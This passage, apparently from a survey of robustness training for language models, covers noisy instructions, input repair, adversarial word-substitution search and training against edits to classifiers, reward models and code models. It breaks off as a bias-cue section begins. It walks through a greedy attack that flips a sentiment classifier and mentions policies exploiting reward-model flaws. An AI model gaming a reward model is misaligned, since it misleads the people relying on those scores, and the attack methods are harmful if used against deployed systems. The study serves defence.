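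| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Comparing a model trained on edited instructions with the untuned model exaggerates the benefit of the edits. For Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, the total gain is 4.3 points, but 2.9 of them come from ordinary instruction tuning and only 1.4 from the edits. Most of the other differences between clean and edited training are half a point or less. The largest, 3.2 points for Qwen-2.5-7B on BBH, recovered part of the score lost by tuning on clean instructions. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 79.9 with no test instructions edited, 12.5 with a quarter edited, and 42.7 with all edited. The score for a partly edited test should fall between the other two, so there may be an error in the scoring.

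The edits did little harm. In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every instruction in one dataset. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on BBH after training on the shuffled instructions than after training on the intact ones (62.3 against 60.9). They suggest that the model can infer the task from the rest of the input. If so, a model can tolerate noisy instructions partly because it relies less on them. Relying less on instructions does little harm when the question makes the task obvious, but it would be a serious fault in a robot that has to choose between two objects on a table. The wrong-instruction test that Li, Tan and colleagues ran on OpenVLA would detect this fault.

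In *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, Bai, Li and colleagues combine noisy instructions with adversarial changes to the embeddings, and tune the share of noisy instructions. With random word replacement, LLaMA-2-7B's F1 scores on eight datasets rose by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Because the method also changes the embeddings, these gains can't be credited to the noisy instructions alone.

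### Repairing the input instead

All of these methods change the model. The alternative is to repair the input before the model sees it. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on three classification tasks with Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. They searched for damaging letter changes or word swaps in the instruction, such as changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment" or "Estimating the emotion".

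To repair a damaged instruction, they showed the model a few examples of damaged and restored instructions and asked it to restore the new one. They also repeated this up to five times, and fine-tuned a version on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts. For comparison, they used the same pairs to train the model to represent both texts similarly at its middle layer. The table gives relative degradation, so lower is better.

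| Method | Word swaps | Letter changes |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Training on representations | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Majority vote over five restored versions | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Repair | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Repeated repair | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated repair, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Replacing words to make the text more probable | 18.2% | 11.0% |

Plain repair removed about four fifths of the loss from letter changes, while training on representations removed less than a third. For word swaps, training did slightly better than plain repair, but fine-tuning the repair step did better than either. This is probably because a misspelling usually leaves enough of the word to identify it, whereas someone who reads "emotion" can't tell that the original word was "sentiment". None of the methods changed average accuracy on clean instructions by more than a point. The repair method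 in the last row made both kinds of damage worse because it swaps in more probable words without regard to what the writer meant.

The comparison doesn't settle whether repair beats training in general, because Agrawal and colleagues tested only one way of training the classifier and did not include plain augmentation. But earlier results also favored repair for typos. Pruthi and colleagues found that correcting the spelling worked much better than adversarial training, and in claim matching, rewriting the claims in standard English helped more on a new source than distillation did. Zhu and colleagues found an exception in reasoning problems, where spell-checking did not reliably restore accuracy.

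Repair is usually the better choice when an edit damages a text's form but leaves its content recoverable, as most typos do. It also suits teams that can't retrain the model, for example because they use it through a paid service. An instruction reused for a million inputs needs repairing only once, and a person could proofread it, but repairing a million separate user messages takes a million extra calls.

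Training makes more sense than repairing the input when there is no obvious original to restore. A paraphrase is already correct English, so a repair model has nothing to fix. Li, Tan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving a robot three paraphrases at every step, comparing the resulting actions and choosing the one closest to the others. The model handled all the paraphrases badly, so the success rate was 53.2%, not clearly better than the 47.6% with one paraphrase and far below the 85.6% with the original sentence. Retraining took about an hour and removed the drop in success.

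Correcting the input is risky when an unusual form carries information. The correction step may change a rare surname into a common word, or a variable name into one that the program never defines. In a spam filter, a spelling such as "fr3e" is evidence of spam, and correcting it makes the message look more innocent. A team can instead give the model both the original and the corrected text, or train on edited copies and leave the input uncorrected.

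## Edits drawn from fixed rules and edits found by search

A team that wants to misspell half of its training reviews can choose the misspellings at random or follow a rule that involves neither chance nor the model, such as putting every word in capitals or keeping the candidate rewrite that differs most from the original. It can also search for the misspellings that most increase the current model's loss. Searching targets the worst-case loss rather than the average, but it takes more computation, and the evidence that it produces better training data is mixed.

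### The parts of a search

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) splits attacks on language models into four parts. The goal function determines whether an edit has succeeded, for instance in changing a classifier's label. The transformation proposes edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints reject edits that stray too far from the original, and the search method decides which of the remaining edits to try and in what order. The table describes three of the 16 attacks in the TextAttack library. All three also leave common words such as "the" unchanged.

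| Attack | Goal | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Change the label | Swap a word for one with a similar embedding | Same part of speech, similar word and sentence embeddings | Greedy, most important words first |
| Pruthi and colleagues' typos | Change the label | Swap, delete, insert or mistype a letter | No short words, limited number of words changed | Greedy |
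| Morpheus | Lower a translation's BLEU score | Change a word's inflection | No others | Greedy |

An edit type in a taxonomy corresponds to a transformation and its constraints. The library's augmentation tool uses only those two parts, so it can randomly apply the same kind of synonym swaps that TextFooler searches through.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the sentence "A warm and funny film with a perfect ending" a 0.94 probability of being positive, and a greedy search has to bring that below 0.5. The search first deletes each word in turn, except common ones, and records the new probability.

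| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| funny | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| warm | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| ending | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The program then replaces words in that order, starting with "perfect". For each word, it looks up others with similar embeddings and discards those that break a constraint. It rejects "perfectly" because it is an adverb, and "laughable" as a replacement for "funny" because the meanings differ too much. It tries the remaining candidates, keeps the one that gives the lowest probability, and moves on to the next word.

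| Word | Candidates and resulting probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | flawless 0.91, ideal 0.78, spotless 0.66 | spotless |
| funny | amusing 0.63, comical 0.54 | comical |
| warm | cosy 0.52, toasty 0.43 | toasty |

The third swap changes the classifier's label, so the program stops with "A toasty and comical film with a spotless ending", which is clumsy but still positive. Real classifiers make mistakes like this. Morris and colleagues describe a BERT model that classified "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. With a looser similarity limit, the program would probably have chosen "laughable", and the copy would have had the wrong label.

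The search called the classifier 13 times. If "film" and "ending" also have two possible replacements each, trying every combination would take 323 calls. In general, a text of $N$ words with $M$ replacements for each has $(M+1)^N-1$ edited versions, or about $7\times10^{20}$ for 20 words with ten replacements each. Greedy search skips most of these versions, so it can miss the most damaging edit. Here it never tried "ideal" together with "amusing". A damaging edit may therefore exist even if the search finds none.

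### Why stored edits go stale

Suppose the team adds the edited sentence to its training set with a positive label. After some training, the model gives it a probability of 0.93, about the same as the original. The model can learn little more from the stored copy, which reflects a mistake it used to make. A new search might now find that "an ideal finale" lowers the probability to 0.40.

Testing a model on stored edits can be misleading, as results in Yoo and Qi's *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) show. They collected 1,000 TextFooler edits of IMDB reviews that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. A second BERT model, which they had trained on edits found by A2T, a search that needs less computation, labelled 94% of these correctly. But when TextFooler searched again, against the second model, it succeeded on 66% of reviews, compared with 85% for the ordinary model.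 The training had therefore prevented less than a quarter of the successful attacks, although the 94% score on stored edits suggested that it had almost solved the problem.

The remedy is to repeat the search during training. Work on images often does this for every batch of examples, but text attacks are too slow, and they usually need a second model in memory to check that the meaning has stayed similar. Yoo and Qi therefore search once before each epoch, or pass through the training data. They also made the search itself faster. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which takes a separate call to the model for each word. A2T ranks word $i$ by

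$$I(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\big\rVert_1,$$

the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's embedding $e_i$. A single forward and backward pass gives this number for every word. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with the new ranking, and 5,988 with a smaller model for checking similarity as well.

Even at six seconds per review, one search over 20,000 training reviews takes 33 hours. Yoo and Qi stop attacking reviews once the edited copies equal 20% of the training set, and on IMDB this share gave a more robust model than larger shares did. When an attack fails, their program moves on to another review, so the search gets slower as the model becomes harder to fool.

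Searching for edits once and storing them may be the worst compromise. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), Ivgi and Berant found that random edits made before training gave more robust models than edits found by search before training, and they call the common practice of using such pre-searched edits misguided. Repeating the search throughout training gave the best robustness but took 20 to 270 times as long as ordinary training. Sampling many random edits during training and keeping the most damaging came close to the full search but was also very slow. These results fit the idea that searching is worthwhile only while the edits it finds reflect the current model.

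### A comparison from 2022

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares seven ways of training BERT to classify film reviews. Two methods made edited copies of the training reviews before training began. SSMBA masks some words and has a language model fill the gaps, and back-translation translates the text into another language and back. Three methods searched for word substitutions during training, and two added adversarial noise to the embeddings. The table gives the average success rate of four attack programs, so lower is better. The MR dataset consists of single sentences, while IMDB reviews are much longer.

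| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Training time, IMDB (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 79 |
| SSMBA copies | 60.3% | 61.0% | 113 |
| Back-translated copies | 56.5% | 41.6% | 211 |
| A2T search | 56.1% | 59.5% | 1,601 |
| A2T search with language-model substitutes | 57.2% | 49.2% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack search | 56.1% | 52.6% | 1,495 |
| Embedding noise, LDS | 61.5% | 71.4% | 163 |
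| Embedding noise, PGD | 60.5% | 66.2% | 158 |

In experiments by Altinisik and colleagues, back-translation was within half a point of the best search on MR. On IMDB, it beat every search by at least 7 points and took about a seventh of the time. They suggest that long reviews let back-translation produce more varied text. These results don't support their conclusion that searching during training is the most effective defence. Embedding noise offered almost no protection on MR and made the model easier to attack on IMDB.

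The exact ranking deserves little weight because Yoo and Qi tested some of the same methods and got the opposite result. In their tests on IMDB, A2T attacks on BERT succeeded 12.7% of the time after A2T training and 33.1% after training on back-translated copies. Altinisik and colleagues reported 51.1% and 36.4%, respectively, for the same attack. Yoo and Qi gave both methods about the same number of copies, while Altinisik and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper, which may explain part of the difference. Overall, searching took much more computation and sometimes worked better.

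### Noise that misses the typos

Newer results also show that embedding noise is a weak defence against word substitutions. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested defences on the full test sets of six datasets. They included only methods that need no synonym list, so their benchmark leaves out training on edited copies. The table gives results for RoBERTa on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are different ways of adding adversarial noise to the embeddings.

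| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling (TTSO++) | 94.8% | 48.9% | 1.1 |

The best method, temperature scaling, doesn't use edits. During training it divides the model's raw scores by about ten before converting them to probabilities. Such a large gain from so little extra computation is a reason for caution. A greedy search depends on small changes in probability. In the example above, the program kept "spotless" because it lowered the probability to 0.66. If a model gave 0.99 to every version until the label changed, the program would have nothing to guide it, even though damaging edits still existed. Wang and Lin recognise this "illusion of robustness"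 and argue that temperature scaling counteracts it. But dividing the scores during training also encourages the model to produce larger ones, so the model could appear extremely confident to an attack that uses the undivided scores. An attack that rescales the scores first, or uses only the final label, would be a better test.

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, explain why embedding noise helps so little with typos. Their method, SDBN, shifts every number in the embeddings by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. Training therefore covers a small box around each clean sentence, and an edit that breaks a token takes the sentence out of that box. For example, the tokenizer treats "reactivate" as one token, but one small misspelling turns it into three, "react", "via" and "te". These pieces have embeddings far from the original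 word's and push every later word to a new position. Shifting embeddings also can't change how many there are, so if a sentence has six tokens and its misspelled version has eight, no shift can turn one into the other.

The paper is less consistent about how far such edits move a sentence. An appendix describes all the noise the paper examined, including character edits, as small shifts of similar size. The accuracy figures fit the first account better. Cohen and colleagues trained DeBERTa on 1,000 examples from BLESS, a dataset about how pairs of words relate in meaning, and tested it on character edits.

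| Training | Clean | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Embedding noise (SDBN) | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Noise and character edits (SDBN-h) | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

The hybrid in the last row splits each batch between embedding noise and real character edits. For each sentence in the second group, the program picks a kind of edit, such as deleting a letter, and applies it at every position to get a set of candidates $S$. It then chooses

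$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in S}\;\langle g,\;E(z)-E(x)\rangle,$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the clean sentence. The expression estimates how much each candidate would raise the loss, without running the model on any of them. This is why the hybrid is cheap. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters, a batch took 116 milliseconds with ordinary training, 163 with embedding noise and 171 with the hybrid.

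However, a gradient predicts the loss well only near the point where it is computed, and these edits are meant to go further. The ranking may therefore be little better than a guess. The BLESS experiment also lacks a model trained on random character edits, so the gains of 4 to 6 points could come entirely from training on misspelled words.

Cohen and colleagues use a different compromise for models that generate text. They have GPT-5.2 write several noisy versions of each training example, and at each step the model trains on the version that gives the highest loss. The versions can stay the same while the choice among them changes, so the training data is less likely to become outdated as the model learns. With LLaMA-3.2-1B and 200 training examples, this raised exact-match accuracy on SQuAD questions containing soundalike words, such as "their" for "there", from 47.3% to 52.2%. Again,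 they report no comparison with choosing at random from the same versions.

### Single methods and their combination

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study models that give texts a score: retrievers, rerankers and reward models. Success is easy to define for these models. An attack works if an irrelevant passage rises to the top of the search results, or if a worse response outscores a better one. To train against such attacks, Tamber and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

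$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $x'$ is a copy of the text $x$ with a single edit, and $w$ sets the strength. The penalty applies only when the edit raises the score. This suits a search engine that wants to keep junk from climbing the rankings, but it does nothing for an honest page that drops because its author made a typo. The consistency penalty that Wu and colleagues used for reward models discourages both.

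The table gives results for a reward model with three billion parameters. The first three columns show how often a long search raised a worse response's score above a better one's, using simple edits to letters and words, gradient-guided token swaps, or words suggested by a language model. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good response's score.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Suggested words | Inserted sentence |
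|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combination did best or tied for best in three of the four columns. It slightly lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, from 63.3% to 62.9%, but raised the accuracy of a larger reward model. The combination did less well for rerankers, where training on simple edits alone gave better protection against simple edits.

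The advantage of combining methods also depends on how strongly each one is applied. These figures are for medium-strength training. At high strength, training the reward model on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the success rates in the first three columns to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%. These rates are well below the combination's, and ordinary accuracy was almost the same at 62.8%. The combination was clearly better only against inserted sentences. A team worried about edits to existing text might therefore do better to strengthen one good method before adding others.

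### Sampled edits and opponents who search

The main objection to testing on random edits is that an opponent can keep trying. If a random edit fools the model with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Failure rate on random edits | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
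| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Training that cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% is a tenfold improvement for ordinary users, but it makes no practical difference to someone who can try 10,000 edits. Guided searches need fewer attempts because they build on edits that have already moved the score.

Tamber and colleagues found the same pattern in a retriever that they had trained heavily on simple edits. A search through up to 8,192 candidates succeeded 9% of the time against this retriever, compared with 72% against the ordinary one. When they allowed 16 times as many candidates, the success rates rose to 78% and nearly 100%. The training mostly increased the number of candidates an attack had to search, although the smaller search alone would make it look like a solution. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size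 of the search.

This objection applies more strongly to testing with random edits than to training on them. Ivgi and Berant found that training on random edits made models considerably harder to attack by search, and training on back-translated copies did the same in experiments by Altinisik and colleagues. A team can reasonably train on random edits and still use a search to measure how well the training worked.

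The usual reply is that many systems have no such opponent. Cohen and colleagues mainly study everyday variation in what people write, and one of their datasets consists of questions to a bank. A customer who wants to add a card to an app types the question once, perhaps badly, and has no interest in making the model fail. If 10,000 customers a day make a typo and the model misreads 2% of their messages, halving that rate would help 100 people a day, even if a determined attacker could still make the model fail every time. For this purpose the average error rate is the right measure, provided that the test typos resemble the ones customers make. The same choice comes up with images, where *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on a wide range of natural variations as an alternative to training on the most difficult ones.

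The reply doesn't work for spam filters or search rankings, where people profit from finding an edit that works and can reuse it. Nor does it work for reward models, because training a language model to earn high scores, like picking the best of many responses, also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues used their combined method to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from it. At the weaker of two settings for keeping the model close to its starting point, a judge preferred its answers in 46.5% of comparisons and those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.5%. The gain is modest, but the model also drifted less from its starting point, which suggests that it exploited fewer of the reward model's flaws.

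## Whether robustness carries over to other types of edit

A team can train only on the edit types it has thought of, and users and attackers will come up with others. Training on typos might make a model more robust in general, or it might only teach the model to cope with one kind of typo. Researchers test this by training on some edit types and measuring accuracy on a held-out type.

The result means little without two other models for comparison. One is a control that trains for equally long on unedited examples. The other trains on the held-out type, which shows how much improvement was possible. Let $P_t(s)$ be accuracy on edits of type $t$ after training on type $s$, and let $P_t(0)$ be accuracy on the same edits after training on unedited examples. The share of the possible improvement that carries over is

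$$c_{s\to t}=\frac{P_t(s)-P_t(0)}{P_t(t)-P_t(0)}.$$

Suppose that accuracy on paraphrases is 60% after clean training, 64% after training on typos and 70% after training on paraphrases. Training on typos then gives 40% of the improvement that training on paraphrases gives. A negative ratio means that training on the edited data lowered accuracy on the held-out type. If training on the held-out type $t$ itself barely helps, the ratio is meaningless.

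The difficulty of the test depends on the taxonomy. A model trained on swapped letters can be tested on held-out edits such as deleted letters or a change to the future tense, but deleting letters is much more similar to swapping them. A test on a different dataset, like the one Li and colleagues ran on their summarisation method, gives more evidence about new texts than about new edits.

### Nine edits to programming tasks

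In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that write short programs from a description. They edited the description in nine ways and left the code unchanged.

| Level | Edits |
|---|---|
| Character | Random typos; swapped letters; changed capitals |
| Word | Inserted synonyms; substituted synonyms; changed inflections |
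| Sentence | Translation into another language and back; past tense; future tense |

The study used five models with one to seven billion parameters, and ran one of them, CodeLlama-7B, at two levels of numerical precision, which made six setups. It fine-tuned each setup separately on 33 versions of about 30,000 programming tasks, one unedited and 32 edited, producing 198 fine-tuned models. The main test was HumanEval, with 161 Python problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks.

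Not every edit clearly preserves the label. In one original problem, the task is to check whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the edited version, the task is to check "that in the given list of numbers, any two numbers are closer together", which most readers would take to mean every pair. Only the worked examples in the prompt make clear what the program should do.

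The table gives averages over the six models.

| Training | Accuracy, unedited prompts | Accuracy, edited prompts | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Unedited data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Edited data | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that edited data makes code models more robust at a small cost in accuracy. But fine-tuning on unedited data had already produced 20.1 of the 20.6 points gained on edited prompts. The remaining half point is less than one problem out of 161, and it comes entirely from CodeLlama:

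| Model | Edited prompts, trained on unedited data | Edited prompts, trained on edited data | Relative degradation, unedited data | Relative degradation, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 23.6% | 23.8% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3% | 14.7% | −3.6% | −3.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B, full precision | 25.4% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 11.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 31.3% | 33.0% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
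| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% | 15.2% |

If CodeLlama counts once instead of twice, the average gain is 0.1 points. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, got worse on both measures.

The models did surprisingly badly before fine-tuning. StarCoder-1B solved 15.3% of the unedited problems but only 3.4% after sentence-level edits, such as putting the description in the past tense. People would hardly notice some of these changes. The model may have failed for a more basic reason, such as not treating the altered prompt as a function to complete, and any fine-tuning on programming tasks might fix that.

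The paper includes a full table of results by training set (rows) and test set (columns) only for StarCoder-1B, the smallest model.

| Training data | Unedited | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unedited | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Character | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% | 14.5% |
| Word | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% | 15.0% |
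| Sentence | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| All nine edits | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 17.7% |

In six cells of the table, a model was trained on one level of edit and tested on another. Four of these models scored 0.8 to 3.2 points below the model trained on unedited data, and two scored 0.2 and 0.9 points above it. Even the largest loss is only about five problems, so the table can't rank the training sets finely, but it gives no sign that robustness to one level carries over to another. Word-level training lowered accuracy even on word-level edits. On the mixed test, which is the closest to real use, the model trained on unedited data did best.

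The model solved fewer problems with sentence-level edits after word-level training than after clean training, 16.8% against 18.9%. Its relative degradation was nevertheless lower, 1.8% against 11.3%, which makes word-level training look like a success. The degradation was low because accuracy on unedited prompts had also dropped, to 17.1%. The same effect explains why Liu and colleagues recommend character, word and mixed edits over sentence-level ones, although sentence-level training gave StarCoder-1B higher accuracy than word-level training on every test.

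The three character-level edits give the one encouraging result:

| Training data | Unedited | Typos | Swapped letters | Changed capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 17.5% | 18.7% | 14.8% |
| Typos | 18.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| Swapped letters | 18.6% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| Changed capitals | 19.6% | 17.3% | 18.1% | 16.3% |

For the model trained on clean data, changed capitals were the most damaging edit. Training on changed capitals recovered 1.5 points of that loss, training on typos recovered 1.2, and training on swapped letters recovered 1.5. Nearly all of the benefit therefore carried over from other types of edit, though it amounted to about two problems. When the model was tested on typos and swapped letters, no edited training set beat the clean one.

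The significance tests comparing edited with unedited training measure only relative degradation, so they can't show that edited training produced more correct programs. The p-value for character-level edits is also wrong. The paper gives $3.2\times10^{-10}$ from 24 pairs of models, but the smallest value this test can produce with 24 pairs is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of a little under 0.001. On the mixed test, with six pairs, none of the differences was significant.

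Liu and colleagues also varied the share of edited examples from 0% to 100%. Over that range, accuracy on unedited prompts fell by less than five points, and relative degradation fell by up to 20 points. Shares below 30% had little effect, and the results did not improve steadily, because they depended on which edits each random sample contained. With the share fixed at 60%, doubling the training set cut relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models, and tripling it mostly brought no further improvement. The study did not include a doubled set of unedited tasks for comparison. Since clean fine-tuning produced most of the improvement elsewhere in the study, it may have done so here too.

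### Edits that a model notices

Training on capitals may have helped because capitals did so much harm in the first place. To explain such differences between edit types, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) propose in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* that the edits that hurt a model most are those it can most easily learn to detect. They call this ease of learning the edit's learnability.

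To measure it, they take a set of reviews and give each one a label of 0 or 1 at random, regardless of what it says. They then edit a fraction $p$ of the reviews labelled 1 and leave all the others alone. A model that trains on this data can't predict the labels from the content, so the only useful clue is the edit. Finally, they take the test reviews labelled 1 and compare the model's accuracy with and without the edit:

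$$\text{learnability}(p)=\Pr[f(g(x))=1]-\Pr[f(x)=1],$$

where $g(x)$ is the edited review and $f$ the model's answer. A model that has fully learned the clue answers 1 for every edited review and 0 for every unedited one, so the difference is 1. If the model never noticed the edit, the difference is 0.

When $p$ was 1, every model scored close to 1 on every edit, but differences appeared when edits were rare. At $p=0.01$, where only one training review in 200 is edited, models could still detect some edits but not others. Zhang and colleagues combine the results at eight values of $p$, from 0.001 to 1, into one score that weights the small values more heavily. On film reviews, the most learnable edits were number-for-letter spellings such as "qui3t" (2.07) and lookalike letters with accents (1.93), probably because both break words into unusual tokens. Keyboard typos scored 1.58 and misplaced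 spaces 1.36.

They then tested the same four models on edited text, both after normal training and after training with edited copies added to the data. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability and change in accuracy when the test text is edited | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Learnability and improvement from training on the edit | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

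The first row is the main finding. The edits that were easiest to detect in one experiment did the most damage in another, to models that had never seen them in training. The second row adds less than it seems to. Let $A_0$ be accuracy on clean text, $A_1$ accuracy on edited text, and $A_2$ accuracy on edited text after training on it. The damage is $A_0-A_1$ and the improvement is $A_2-A_1$. If training brings $A_2$ back to roughly $A_0$, the two are nearly equal, and whatever predicts one will predict the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement does not fully explain the second result, but they say they have not shown a causal link.

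The study did not test whether robustness to one type of edit carries over to another, since each model was trained and tested on the same edit. All eight edits change the surface of the text, so the results may not extend to paraphrases. The study covers TextRNN, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which are small and old by current standards, on tasks with two possible answers. The experiment does show that a model needs little evidence to learn the traces of an edit generator when those traces correlate with a label.

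### Counterfactual data by edit type

Robustness may also fail to carry over between types of label-changing edit. Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes it a contradiction. If the training edits only ever change the verb, the model may stop using the number to predict the label.

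They show why with a simple linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $x_2$ be a feature that really does indicate the label, such as the number of children, with average value $y\mu_2$. Each edited copy has the opposite label, but the editor changed only the verb, so $x_2$ stays as it was. Over the originals and copies together, the average product of the label and $x_2$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[y\,x_2]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(-y)\,x_2]=\tfrac12\mu_2-\tfrac12\mu_2=0.$$

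Training on counterfactual copies cancels the link between the label and features that nobody edited, so the model gives those features no weight. This is the purpose of counterfactual data when the features are misleading, but it also removes useful ones. Joshi and He prove that, under their assumptions, training on such copies is worse than using none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

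The test of whether robustness carries over to other types of edit used RoBERTa and the revisions that crowd workers had written for Kaushik and colleagues. The baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary natural language inference examples. Each of the other models trained on 700 ordinary examples and 700 revised versions with one type of edit. Bold marks results on the type used in training.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation | Words deleted |
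|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | **75.3%** | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Eleven of the fifteen held-out results are below the baseline. The worst is for negation after training on insertions, a fall of 14 points. Phrase replacement carried over best, but a phrase can be a single word, so this type includes some word replacement.

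A second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gave nearly the opposite result. Ten of its twelve held-out results were above the baseline, and training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. The share of the possible improvement that carried over still varied widely. It was 56% from replaced phrases to replaced words, 17% from replaced words to negation, and −23% from negation to replaced words. One likely reason for the better results is that revised examples made up only 7% of this training set, compared with half of the other, so the model could learn the unedited features from thousands of ordinary examples. The baseline was also weaker, which left more room to improve.

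The variety of edits mattered more than the number of examples. When Joshi and He added edit types one at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on inference examples from other sources. Adding more revised examples helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data worked better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and links what improvement there was to more varied word sequences.

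The crowd workers often inserted "not" or "no" to create a contradiction, which made negation words an even better clue to that label than in the ordinary data. On examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### From one misleading cue to another

The best evidence for carry-over comes from cues that push a model towards a wrong answer. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one such cue, a remark by the user that a particular option might be correct. The training target was the model's own reasoning on the same question without the remark. They then tested the model on eight other cues, using questions from other datasets. They also trained a control model on the same kind of reasoning, but with no cues in its prompts.

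The table shows how much more often the model gave the wrong answer favoured by the cue when the cue was present than when it was absent. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often the answer changed.

| Cue | Before | Control | Trained on the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
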